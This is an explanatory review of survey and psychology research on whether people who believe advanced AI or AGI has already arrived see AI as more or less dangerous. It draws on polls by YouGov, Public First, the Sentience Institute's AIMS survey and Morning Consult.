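# Does Believing That Advanced AI Has Already Arrived Change How Dangerous People Think It Is?

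## What people may mean when they say advanced AI is already here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks a human can do. For most of the term's history, it described something in the future. Researchers argued about when such a system would arrive, and some warned that it could escape human control and cause civilisation-scale harm, even human extinction. Some members of the public and some AI researchers now think it has arrived. That belief could make people more afraid of a catastrophe, make them less afraid, or have no effect. It could also change what they want governments to do about AI, because the case for safety rules often rests on a future danger.

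"Advanced AI is already here" can mean several different things, and a person who accepts one of these claims can reject another. Anyone studying whether the belief changes people's views of the danger has to specify which claim they are asking about.

### AGI and the terms around it

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 paper on how to test for general intelligence, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure AGI, and definitions differ widely in how capable a system must be to qualify.

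Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's 2023 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), reprinted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AI to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts psychological tests for humans to check ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a looser popular view, on which a system counts as AGI if it already writes, codes and analyses better than the average person. The same chatbot can fail Suleyman and Bhaskar's test, pass the popular one and land in the middle on the psychological one. On the psychological test, GPT-5 scored 57% in October 2025, against 27% for the older GPT-4, with long-term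 memory among the worst gaps. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so its score is more useful as an example of how the test works than as a measure of AI today.

Definitions also differ in what they leave out. Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI exists, a claim that readers immediately disputed under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Chen and the co-authors do not require AGI to be autonomous. They compare today's language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as giving accurate answers only when asked. This omission matters for risk because someone who believes in an oracle has less reason to fear that it will pursue its own aims than someone who believes in an independent agent. Both would answer yes if a poll asked whether AGI exists.

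Many writers use "human-level AI" as a synonym for AGI, but the terms can mean different things. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences, and describes a hypothetical company that unveils a human-level AI and excuses its failures by saying that most people would fail too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is also no agreement on which humans, tasks or resources the comparison assumes. So a manager may think that human-level AI has arrived, because the software drafts reports as well as the staff do, but deny that AGI has arrived, because the software could not take over an unfamiliar job next week.

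Survey respondents also distinguish AGI from human-level AI, though not in the order an expert would predict. In its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute asked US adults when each would arrive, without defining either term. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports median answers of two years for AGI and five years for human-level AI. The questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, imply the reverse order, with human-level AI easier to achieve.

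Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that generality alone would not cause such a change, because a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. An office worker who thinks a chatbot is as clever as any colleague, but sees the firm running much as it did five years ago, might believe that AGI has arrived but transformative AI has not.

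Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a higher threshold, beyond what large groups of top experts could do together. Many warnings of extinction concern this kind of system. Someone who thinks AGI has already arrived as a competent all-round assistant can consistently believe that superintelligence is decades away or impossible.

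Sentient AI is different again, because sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain and pleasure, and a machine might be sentient without being especially capable. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, suggested that the company's language model LaMDA was self-aware. A person could agree with him and still think LaMDA was nowhere near AGI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports from AIMS data that about one in five US adults say some AI is sentient now, but we can't tell from that answer alone what they think about AGI.

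### What counts as thinking AI dangerous

"Dangerous" can also mean several things. A person can judge how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, how much it worries them, and how high it should rank among the problems that governments deal with, and each of these judgments can change without the others changing.

In October 2023, researchers asked 400 registered US voters to rate how likely and how severe various large-scale AI risks were. The voters put extinction among the most severe, but information warfare, loss of privacy and economic instability among the most likely. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews that study along with polls from early 2023, in which 28% of Americans saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years. Only 22% were "very worried" about AI. Both American and British respondents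 were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and several other dangers, so even people who took the risk from AI seriously did not necessarily rank it first.

Part of the gap between judging a risk and worrying about it comes from how people think about danger. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes risk as analysis, which is deliberate reasoning about a hazard, from risk as feelings, which is a fast, instinctive reaction to it. Pollsters mostly study the first. In a database of 189 public opinion studies on AI, Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions concerned what people know or think, and 4% what they feel. Questions about "concern" fall between the two. A respondent who is "very concerned" about extinction may mean that it is likely, or only that it would be terrible if it happened, and the pollster cannot tell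 which.

People's estimates of the risk from AI and their confidence in those estimates can change somewhat independently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a public Harvard event about existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity or its long-term prospects). After a talk and discussion, the median estimate of that risk, assuming advanced AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People also became more confident in their estimates and more inclined to make the risk a global priority. But the correlation between a person's change in estimate and their change in confidence was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 would mean the two changed in perfect step. The audience had chosen to attend, so we can infer little about the wider public from the levels of their answers.

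### Dread, liking and distance

Psychologists studied fear of new technologies for decades before chatbots existed. From the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and collaborators asked people to rate dozens of hazards, including nuclear power, on qualities such as controllability, newness and how well they were understood. The ratings formed two clusters, dread (how uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal a hazard seems) and unfamiliarity (how new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show its harm it seems). Ordinary people's judgments of risk tracked dread most closely and often had little to do with how many deaths a hazard caused.

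Believing that AGI has arrived could make AI seem more familiar but harder to control. A system that someone uses every morning is familiar to them, but if they decide that it matches a human mind, they may find it harder to imagine anyone controlling it.

People who like a technology tend to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the opposite. Yet in the real world risk and benefit tend to rise together, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people derive both judgments from one overall feeling about a thing, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic.

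Finucane and colleagues tested whether people judge risk and benefit by feeling. They had 54 Australian psychology students rate the risk and benefit of 23 technologies and activities, from cars to chemical plants. Some students could take as long as they liked, while the others had about five seconds per item. If people rely on feeling, having less time to reason should make the two ratings more negatively correlated. The average correlation across students was −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology, and judgments of the other shifted too.

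The second experiment has held up fairly well. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, who rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text. The link reappeared, except that a text playing down a technology's benefits did not make it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment proves that feelings produce the link, since a more deliberate process could produce the same pattern. Either way, someone who finds a chatbot useful may rate AI as safer for that reason, whatever they think about AGI.

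Psychological distance is the idea most often used to argue that a near danger should frighten people more, and it has the weakest support of the three. In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman proposed that people picture distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. For example, someone might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but think about what to wear if it is tomorrow. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) extends the account to places, other people and hypothetical events. Research on negative events has also linked greater distance to less fear, according to *Too Far to Care?*, a study of how Twitter users reacted to Ebola. On this view, people would picture AGI more concretely if they believed it was already on their phones than if they expected it in 2060.

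The theory did badly, however, in a large test. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, collected data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, including 2,941 in an experiment on distance in time. That experiment found that distance in time shifted abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, whereas the original study had found a large effect of 0.92. The researchers measured abstraction, not fear, so a near threat might still frighten people by some other route. But evidence on climate change points the same way. A literature review by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, found that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, and that making it seem closer does not reliably lead them to act.

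### Three predictions

From all this one can derive three predictions about what belief in arrival does to worry.

Believing that advanced AI has already arrived could make people think it is more dangerous. A machine that can do whatever a skilled human can do can also do the same harm, and if it already exists, people face that danger now rather than in some future generation. Dread should grow with the sense that nobody is in control. This prediction is strongest for people who picture an agent with goals, and weaker for those who picture an oracle. It is also safer not to base much of the prediction on psychological distance, given how that theory fared.

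Believing that AGI has already arrived could make people think it is less dangerous. They heard for years that AGI might end the world, so if they now think it came and the world went on, they may conclude that the warnings were wrong. Familiarity with AI and liking it would also make it seem less dangerous. Whether the conclusion is sound depends on what the warnings were about. Many of them concern a later step, in which AI becomes good enough at programming to improve itself until it reaches superintelligence. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI*, an explainer on these terms, notes that a system might begin that process without qualifying as AGI. People who are reassured because AGI seemed to arrive without disaster may therefore be judging the danger by the wrong threshold.

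Belief in arrival could also have no effect of its own, because something else shapes both the belief and the worry. Age may be one such factor, since young people use AI far more. In a British survey from June 2023, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 74% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with 14% of those aged 45 and over. People who talk to a chatbot daily may be more willing to call it intelligent and also more at ease with it. Trust in the companies that build AI could also influence both. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) identifies trust and experience as key factors in American attitudes, based on a US survey with separate questions on concern, support for further development, and the balance of risks and benefits.

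Both effects may also exist at once in different people. If believing that advanced AI has arrived alarms half the public and reassures the other half by the same amount, the effects would cancel out in the average, so an unchanged average would not prove that the belief doesn't matter.

### Why a simple poll cannot settle it

If a poll found that people who think AGI is here are more worried than people who do not, it would not follow that the belief caused the worry. An invented example shows why.

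Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people read a lot of alarming news about AI. Among these readers, 60% think AGI has arrived and 60% are worried, but believers and non-believers are equally likely to worry. Among the other 500 people, both figures are 20%, and belief and worry are again unrelated. In the whole group, 200 of the 400 believers (300 readers and 100 others) are worried, or 50%, compared with 200 of the 600 non-believers, or 33%. This gap appears only because the news makes people more likely both to think AGI has arrived and to worry, not because believing makes them worry.

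Fear of AI may also lead people to believe that advanced AI is already here. Someone who is frightened of AI may follow it closely, think it more capable than others do, and so decide that it has reached human level. A hidden third factor can mask a real effect as well as create a false one. If believing that AGI has arrived does frighten people, but most believers are young enthusiasts who were relaxed about AI to begin with, a poll might show no difference in fear between believers and everyone else.

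Analysts can correct for age, AI use or trust by comparing people who are alike in those respects, but only if the pollster asked about them. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen respondents different information, for instance that experts think AGI is close, and compare the answers. Random assignment evens out traits such as age and temperament between the groups, even if the pollster didn't ask about them. But a text about powerful AI may also sound like a warning, and respondents may react to its tone as well as to the information.

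## How many people think AI has already reached human level

About 10% to 30% of Americans say that AI has already matched or overtaken people, and the figure depends heavily on the question. The clearest result for AGI itself is 28%, from March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. In 2026, pollsters asked whether AI is more intelligent than people, better at thinking, or conscious, none of which is quite the same as asking whether AGI exists.

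### Who asked, and how

Most of the evidence comes from three organisations. The research company Public First polled 2,052 American adults online in March 2023 and 2,003 people in Britain the same month. It weighted both samples to match each country's population by age, gender, region and social grade. It asked when people expected a human-level AGI to arrive, and respondents could answer that it already had.

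The Sentience Institute designed its AIMS survey to track change over time. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) describe three waves, each with different people: 1,232 US adults in late 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in a supplement that ran from May to July 2023. They recruited from several commercial panels, balanced each sample against census data, removed anyone who failed an attention check, and estimated the margin of error at about three percentage points. The two main waves share nearly all their questions. The supplement added questions about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence.

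The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked how likely it is that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people", and respondents can answer that it already is. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults in April 2023. YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) asked about 1,100 adult citizens each, with a margin of error of about four points. In July 2026 YouGov also asked people to compare AI directly with humans.

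| Date | Pollster and sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Public First, 2,052 US adults | Human-level AGI has already happened | 28% |
| March 2023 | Public First, 2,003 UK adults | Human-level AGI has already been developed | 21% |
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 US adults | AI already is more intelligent than people | 6% (probable) |
| April–May 2023 | Anthis and colleagues, 1,169 US adults | Some existing robots or AIs are sentient | 18.8% |
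| April–May 2023 | Anthis and colleagues, same people | AI is already sentient (asked as a forecast in years) | 20.0% |
| March 2025 | YouGov, 1,132 US citizens | AI already is more intelligent than people | 13% |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov, 1,099 US citizens | AI already is more intelligent than people | 10% |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov, same people | Some AI systems already have consciousness | 7% |
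| July 2026 | YouGov, 1,110 US citizens | AI is better at thinking than the average person | 33% |
| July 2026 | YouGov, same people | AI is better than, or about the same as, the average person | 58% |

### AGI in 2023

Public First gives two figures for the share of Americans who think AI has already reached human level. The summary of its US report gives 28%, with a typical expected arrival date between 2023 and 2029. A later passage gives 21% and a date in the 2030s. That passage matches the British report almost word for word, including the 21%, so Public First probably copied it and forgot to update the numbers. The 28% is the better figure for the United States.

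Many of the people who said yes seem to have applied a modest standard. When Public First asked Americans what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, the most common answer was holding a conversation (47%), ahead of being creative (43%) and discovering a new scientific idea (40%). ChatGPT could already hold a conversation, and a third of the sample had used it. Someone who applied that test in March 2023 could reasonably conclude that human-level AI was here, although AI at the time met hardly any of the formal definitions of AGI.

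The British results also suggest that some of the people who said human-level AGI existed weren't picturing a machine that can do everything. While 21% said it existed, only 15% said AI could provide therapy or counselling at a human level. Even if all of that 15% believed in AGI, more than a quarter of the believers didn't say AI could do that. The true gap may be smaller, because respondents had to tick every ability they thought AI had, and Public First warns that people tend not to tick every box they agree with.

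Public First also asked, without using the term AGI, which animal came closest in intelligence to the most advanced AI of the day. In the US 29% chose a human adult, as did 27% in Britain, and only "don't know" was a more common answer. About 10% in each country chose a dog. The US figure for "human adult" is almost the same as the share who said AGI had arrived, but choosing the closest match from a list of animals is a weaker claim than saying AI has reached human level, since a person might pick "human adult" because a dog can't write an essay.

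A few months later, the AIMS supplement asked respondents how many years away the first AGI was, and let them answer that it had already happened or never would. The median guess was two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence, so the typical respondent expected AI that surpasses humans to arrive no later than AI that equals them. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, explain that they deliberately left all three terms undefined to find out how people interpreted them. Respondents may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean ordinary, all-purpose AI, in which case it would be natural to expect it first.

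These medians, which leave out people who answered "never", also show that fewer than half of the Americans who expected AGI at all thought it was already here in mid-2023. If half or more had said that AGI already existed, the median would have been zero years instead of two. This upper limit is consistent with Public First's 28% but doesn't narrow the estimate much.

### Sentience

AIMS measured belief in only one kind of arrival, sentience, in both 2021 and 2023. The researchers gave respondents a short definition and asked whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. In 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. ChatGPT's release and the public argument over Blake Lemoine and LaMDA both happened between the two main waves, but Anthis and colleagues found no significant change in the answers.

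Anthis and colleagues also asked the 2023 respondents to guess how many years away sentient AI was, and 20.0% said it already existed. That is close to the 18.8% who said yes to the direct question, so people who think AI is sentient now seem to say so however they are asked. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 23.8% said it never could and 38.0% were not sure, but only 10.0% said never on the question about years, which had no "not sure" option. Most of the undecided, and apparently some of the sceptics, must have entered a number of years.

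Many of the people behind the median forecast of five years until sentient AI would have said they didn't know if they had been free to, so the median alone doesn't show that the public expects it soon. On the same question, the share who answered that sentient AI already exists rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, but the researchers had changed the wording in between and advise caution. The yes-or-no question is a safer guide because its wording stayed the same, and belief in sentient AI stayed flat on it.

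Far fewer people say yes to a more concrete question. In Public First's polls, only 8% of Americans and 5% of Britons thought that the most advanced AI could feel pain. Pain is a clear example of a negative experience, and the AIMS definition of sentience mentions suffering, so some of the people who call AI sentient may be thinking of something vaguer, such as awareness or a sense that somebody is there when the chatbot replies. The term "robots/AIs" could also bring to mind androids from films. The definition of the term that AIMS respondents read includes virtual copies of human brains and calls all such systems "intelligent entities", which might encourage respondents to say they are sentient.

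People also attribute less of a mind to AI when they are asked about a type of system they can try themselves. On a scale from 0 to 100, AIMS respondents in 2023 rated AIs in general at an average of 67.1 for thinking analytically and 36.5 for having feelings. For large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, the averages were 57.7 and 31.9. These ratings came from different samples, and the supplement focused more on risk, so the type of system may not explain the whole difference.

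### From 2023 to 2026

Of the survey questions with results for 2026, YouGov's question about intelligence goes back the furthest. In April 2023, probably 6% of Americans said AI was already more intelligent than people, judging by the order in which YouGov lists the answers. The share was 13% in March 2025 and 10% in the spring of 2026. The fall from 13% to 10% is small enough to be chance. If the 6% figure is right, the rise since 2023 is too large to be chance, but the 2023 sample was also drawn differently, which may have affected the result.

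AI became far more capable over the same three years, but the public did not become more convinced that it would overtake them. The combined share who thought this was very likely, somewhat likely or had already happened fell from about 63% in 2023 to 60% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The share who thought it "not likely at all" grew from 9% to 14% between 2025 and 2026. The order of the questions might have contributed to this. In YouGov's published 2026 results, the question comes after a long list of comparisons between AI and professionals, including therapists, judges and stand-up comedians. If YouGov asked the questions in that order, it had just reminded people of many things they think AI does badly.

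Public First's later polling also found little change, with 55% of Americans expecting AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

These polls can't be converted directly into a 2026 figure for AGI, because YouGov's published 2026 questions don't use the term. The gap between YouGov's 10% and Public First's 28% doesn't show that belief fell, since the two pollsters used different questions and samples, and "more intelligent than people" is a higher bar than "human level". Still, the YouGov series makes it hard to argue that belief in arrival has surged since 2023, because a surge large enough to double or triple the 28% should have raised the 10% too.

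### One in ten, or more than half

The largest gap in the table is between two YouGov polls taken less than four months apart. In the spring of 2026, 10% of Americans said AI was already more intelligent than people. In July, 33% said it was better at thinking than the average person, and another 25% said it was about the same. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much between the polls, so the difference in wording probably explains most of the gap.

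The spring question is about the future. To answer "it already is", a respondent has to reject the assumption that AI will "eventually" overtake people, and someone who is half-persuaded can pick "very likely" instead. The July question is about the present and offers "about the same" as an answer. It also compares AI with an average person, while "people" in the spring question could just as well mean the best people, or humanity as a whole. Someone who thinks a chatbot outthinks an average person but not a good physicist can consistently answer yes in July and no in the spring.

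Respondents' answers depended heavily on which human they were comparing AI with. They split almost evenly over whether AI is better or worse at thinking than the average college professor (30% to 29%), but AI led a high school student by 27 points and a toddler by 45. While 52% said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 51% said so of Joe Biden, only 23% said so of the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Members of each party were much more likely to rank AI above the other party than above their own. Answering such questions is partly a way of insulting someone, and it's hard to know how much this also affects the answers about the "average person".

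The kind of thinking matters as well. In the same poll, 44% said AI was better than humans at questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning the figures were 33% and 28%. For creativity they were 25% and 37%, so more people put humans ahead. In the spring YouGov had gone further and asked how AI compares with people who do various things for a living. Each respondent rated 15 of 22 tasks, and a majority put AI level with the professionals or above them at only four:

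- translating languages (67%)
- predicting the weather (56%)
- personalised content recommendations (55%)
- creating software (54%)

The figure was 43% for scientific research and medical diagnosis, 30% for driving, 24% for therapy and 20% for judging court cases. These answers suggest that most Americans would say AGI has not arrived if the term is defined strictly, as a system that can do nearly all intellectual tasks. A majority might well say it has arrived if the system only has to out-think an ordinary person.

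YouGov then asked how well AI would do the same tasks in ten years, and the answers changed little. The share who expected AI to match or beat professionals rose most for driving, from 30% to 42%. For 19 of the 22 tasks, it rose by six points or less, or fell. So many of the people who think AI falls short of human professionals today seem to see this as a lasting limit. By contrast, many researchers who deny that AGI has arrived expect it before long.

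In another YouGov tracker, respondents choose the statement they most agree with from a list. Our World in Data (2026) records one of the options as "Most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans". Robots include vacuum cleaners and welding arms, so a person who is certain that the best AI systems have passed human level could still reject this statement. The tracker therefore doesn't measure how many people think AI has reached human level, and it doesn't belong in the same series as the questions about AI.

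Wording may also explain why so few people told YouGov that AI is conscious. Only 7% did in 2026, well below the 18.8% who told AIMS in 2023 that some AI was sentient. But YouGov asked how likely AI was to "eventually develop consciousness", with "they already have" as one of several answers, whereas AIMS asked directly about AIs that exist now. The surveys also used different words, "conscious" and "sentient", which many people, but not all, treat as synonyms. So the two figures cannot show that belief in machine minds has fallen.

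### Who believes it

Young people use AI the most, but polls give no sign that they are more likely to think it has already surpassed human intelligence. In March 2025, 8% of Americans under 30 told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people, compared with 15% of those aged 45 to 64 and 14% of those over 65. Yet 21% of the under-30s used AI tools at least daily, compared with only 3% of the over-65s. A year later, the under-30s were at 8% again, while the over-65s had dropped to 7%. These gaps are uncertain because each age group contains only two or three hundred people. In 2025, the young were also more likely to think it "very likely" that AI would eventually overtake people, at 32% compared with 19% of the over-65s, but that difference had gone by 2026.

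In the latest poll, from 2026, answers differed more clearly by income than by age. Among people with a family income under $50,000, 14% said AI was already more intelligent than people, compared with 4% of those on $100,000 or more. The 2025 gap was in the same direction but small (16% and 12%). One possible reason is that better-paid people more often use AI for work they know well, and so notice more of its mistakes, but we can't test that with YouGov's figures. People without a college degree were also slightly more likely to say so in 2026 (11%, compared with 7% of those with a degree). Party made little difference, with 11% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats giving this answer.

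In July 2026 YouGov found that people who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say that AI beats humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. Using AI may raise people's opinion of it, or people who already think well of it may use it more. But people can think highly of AI's answers without concluding that it has overtaken humanity. In 2025, under-30s used AI more than any other age group and were the least likely to say that it had.

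## Whether people who think so worry more or less

Nobody appears to have published survey results showing whether people who think AI has already caught up with humans are more or less worried about extinction than people who don't. The indirect evidence is mixed. Americans who attribute more of a mind to chatbots tend to see less danger in AI. But in some polls, people who use AI every week, or who say they know a great deal about it, are more worried than everyone else.

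### The missing table

Pollsters often ask the same people both questions. YouGov (2024) found that 14% of Americans thought AI was already more intelligent than people, and that 39% were very or somewhat concerned that it would cause the end of the human race. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported 13% and 37% for March 2025. YouGov breaks down the answers to each question by age, party, income and region, but not by answers to the other question.

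The published totals don't show whether people who think advanced AI has already arrived worry more or less than others. The totals are consistent with all of that 13% being worried about extinction, along with 28% of everyone else, or with none of them being worried and 43% of everyone else being worried.

Even if every believer was worried, believers would make up only 13 of the 37 percentage points, so at least about two-thirds of the worried people did not say that AI had already overtaken humans. Most of the fear of extinction that YouGov found must come from something else, such as what people expect from future AI. A looser definition of arrival would allow more overlap, since 58% of Americans said in July 2026 that AI thinks at least as well as the average person. But more people also report worry when the question is looser. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age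 Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share concerned about a potential threat to human survival at 73%.

It's tempting to compare groups of people instead, since YouGov gives both answers for each group.

| Group, March 2025 | AI already is more intelligent than people | Concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 8% | 27% |
| Aged 30 to 44 | 13% | 42% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 15% | 41% |
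| Aged 65 and over | 14% | 35% |
| Northeast | 15% | 33% |
| Midwest | 14% | 34% |
| South | 11% | 40% |
| West | 15% | 38% |

Belief and worry seem to go together across age groups, since people under 30 had the lowest figures for both. But Southerners were the least likely of any region to say that AI had overtaken people and the most likely to worry about extinction. We can't tell from either pattern how worried believers are, because the Southerners who believe and the Southerners who worry may be different people. Most of the groups are also so small that many of the differences could be due to chance.

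A pollster who has asked both questions can easily cross-tabulate the answers. The Argument (2026), a magazine, did this for two kinds of worry in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction was possible and still didn't put AI in their top two. Lakshya Jain of The Argument suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. The relationship between worry and believing that advanced AI has arrived could likewise depend on whether worry is measured by how likely people think the danger is or by how high they rank it as an issue.

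In the 2023 supplement to the Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, the same 1,099 people said how concerned they were about extinction, whether AI was already more intelligent than people, whether any existing AI was sentient, and how many years away AGI was. Pauketat and colleagues report the answers to each question separately. The individual responses are free to download from the survey's page, so anyone with statistical software could make a first version of the missing table, comparing concern about extinction across the other answers.

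However, that table would detect only a large difference. If a tenth of the sample thought AI had already overtaken people, that would be about 110 people, and a gap of less than about ten points between them and everyone else could easily be due to chance. The table would also describe opinion in mid-2023, when most Americans had never used a chatbot.

### People who see a mind in AI tend to fear it less

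The closest published evidence is about mind attribution, which means believing that a machine has abilities such as reasoning, feeling or having goals. Pauketat and colleagues asked people to what extent the language models of 2023 had each of 14 such abilities, and averaged the answers into a single score. They compared this score with three measures of fear, each an average of the answers to three questions.

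The index of existential risk combines the views that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that humanity will not be able to control powerful AI, and that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world. The index of perceived threat covers harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. The third index, called caution, measures support for global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, so it reflects unease about blurring the line between people and machines as much as fear of disaster.

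People who attributed more of a mind to language models scored lower on fear, threat and caution. They also trusted AI more, felt more positive emotions towards it, such as awe and admiration, and were more concerned about how people treat it. Pauketat and colleagues describe two negatively correlated clusters of attitudes, one of fear, threat and caution, and the other of mind attribution, trust, warmth and moral concern.

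A second analysis of the same respondents gives a rough idea of how strong such links are. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured perceived risk with four questions, one about extinction and three about harm. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.43 with trust in AI. Squaring that gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 18%. That is a lot for two attitudes in a survey, but it leaves most of the differences in perceived risk unexplained. The analysis didn't include mind attribution or belief in arrival, so the figure indicates how strongly the two clusters oppose each other, but not how either belief relates to perceived risk.

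These results appear to support the prediction that belief in arrival reassures people. They also fit the affect heuristic, the tendency of people who like a technology to judge its risks to be low. But four of the 14 capacities in the mind attribution score are being friendly with humans, understanding human values, upholding human values and maintaining "human-safe goals". Someone who thinks that chatbots have human-safe goals has already more or less said that chatbots are not a threat. The score would therefore tend to correlate with less fear even if thinking of AI as intelligent had no effect on fear.

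Pauketat and colleagues also used factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike, to sort the 14 capacities into three groups. The largest group, which accounted for 39% of the variation in the answers, combined intellect and good nature. People who rated language models as rational also tended to rate them as friendly and safe. The second group (22%) contained seeking power, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals. The third (12%) contained having feelings and experiencing emotions. So people with high overall scores mostly see language models as clever and helpful. Someone who sees them as cold and scheming would rate them high on power-seeking but low on friendliness and feelings, and could easily end up with a middling overall score.

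This matters because believing that advanced AI has arrived should most alarm people who picture it as an agent with goals, and the overall score is a poor way to identify them. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that future research look at how these self-directed capacities relate to fears about existential risk and autonomy. The data are public, so somebody could also calculate this without running a new survey.

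Some survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they read or to rate everything highly. This common problem probably doesn't explain the negative correlation between mind attribution and perceived threat, because it would raise both scores together and push the correlation in a positive direction. The true negative relationship may therefore be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

It is harder to tell which causes which. Thinking of a chatbot as a rational, friendly mind might calm people, but Pauketat and colleagues point out that fear could also make people less willing to grant that a machine has a mind. General enthusiasm for technology could also lead people both to see a mind in a chatbot and to worry less.

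There is also some evidence that seeing a mind in AI doesn't always mean trusting it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people rated how capable a language model was of consciousness and other mental states. They then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing a language model's advice. People who thought the model was more conscious were no more inclined to follow the advice, and people who attributed more experience to it were less inclined to. Taking advice is very different from judging the risk of extinction, but this experiment measured what people did, whereas the AIMS respondents only reported how much they trusted AI.

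The AIMS correlations are moderate evidence that people who think well of today's AI fear it less. They are only weak evidence about people who think AI has reached human level, partly because attributing a mind to AI is not the same as thinking that AGI has arrived.

### Regular users expected more and worried more

The best evidence on the other side is Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, a report on a survey of 2,203 US adults in April 2023, during the early months of ChatGPT. Seven in ten thought that current AI tools could achieve AGI, as did 83% of people who used AI every week. About two in three weekly users thought existing tools could achieve sentience, compared with just over one in three people who had never used an AI tool. Four in five AI users thought that tools like ChatGPT had the potential to think independently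 and act without human input.

Seven in ten of these regular users were also concerned that AI tools pose an existential threat to humans, compared with a little over six in ten adults overall. The gap between regular users and everyone else is slightly larger than this, because the overall figure includes the users.

Morning Consult didn't publish the overlap between belief and worry, but its figures for weekly users set a minimum. Among them, 83% thought current tools could reach AGI and 70% were worried about an existential threat. Those shares add up to 153%, so at least 53% of weekly users must have been in both groups. That means at least about 64% of those who thought the tools could reach AGI were worried. But we can't tell whether belief goes with more or less worry, because we don't know how many of the other 17% of weekly users were worried.

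The survey is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because "capable of achieving" AGI is a vague phrase. A respondent might mean that ChatGPT is already an AGI, that it will become one after a few more updates, or only that this kind of technology could become one someday. A few weeks earlier, Public First found that 28% of Americans thought human-level AGI had already happened, so most of Morning Consult's 70% probably meant one of the weaker claims.

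Weekly users were also more likely to agree with nearly everything Morning Consult asked about, including that AI could reach AGI, that it could become sentient and that it was a threat. Some of this difference may reflect real beliefs, and some may come from a habit of agreeing with survey questions. That habit would produce the pattern Morning Consult found, but the AIMS result went against it.

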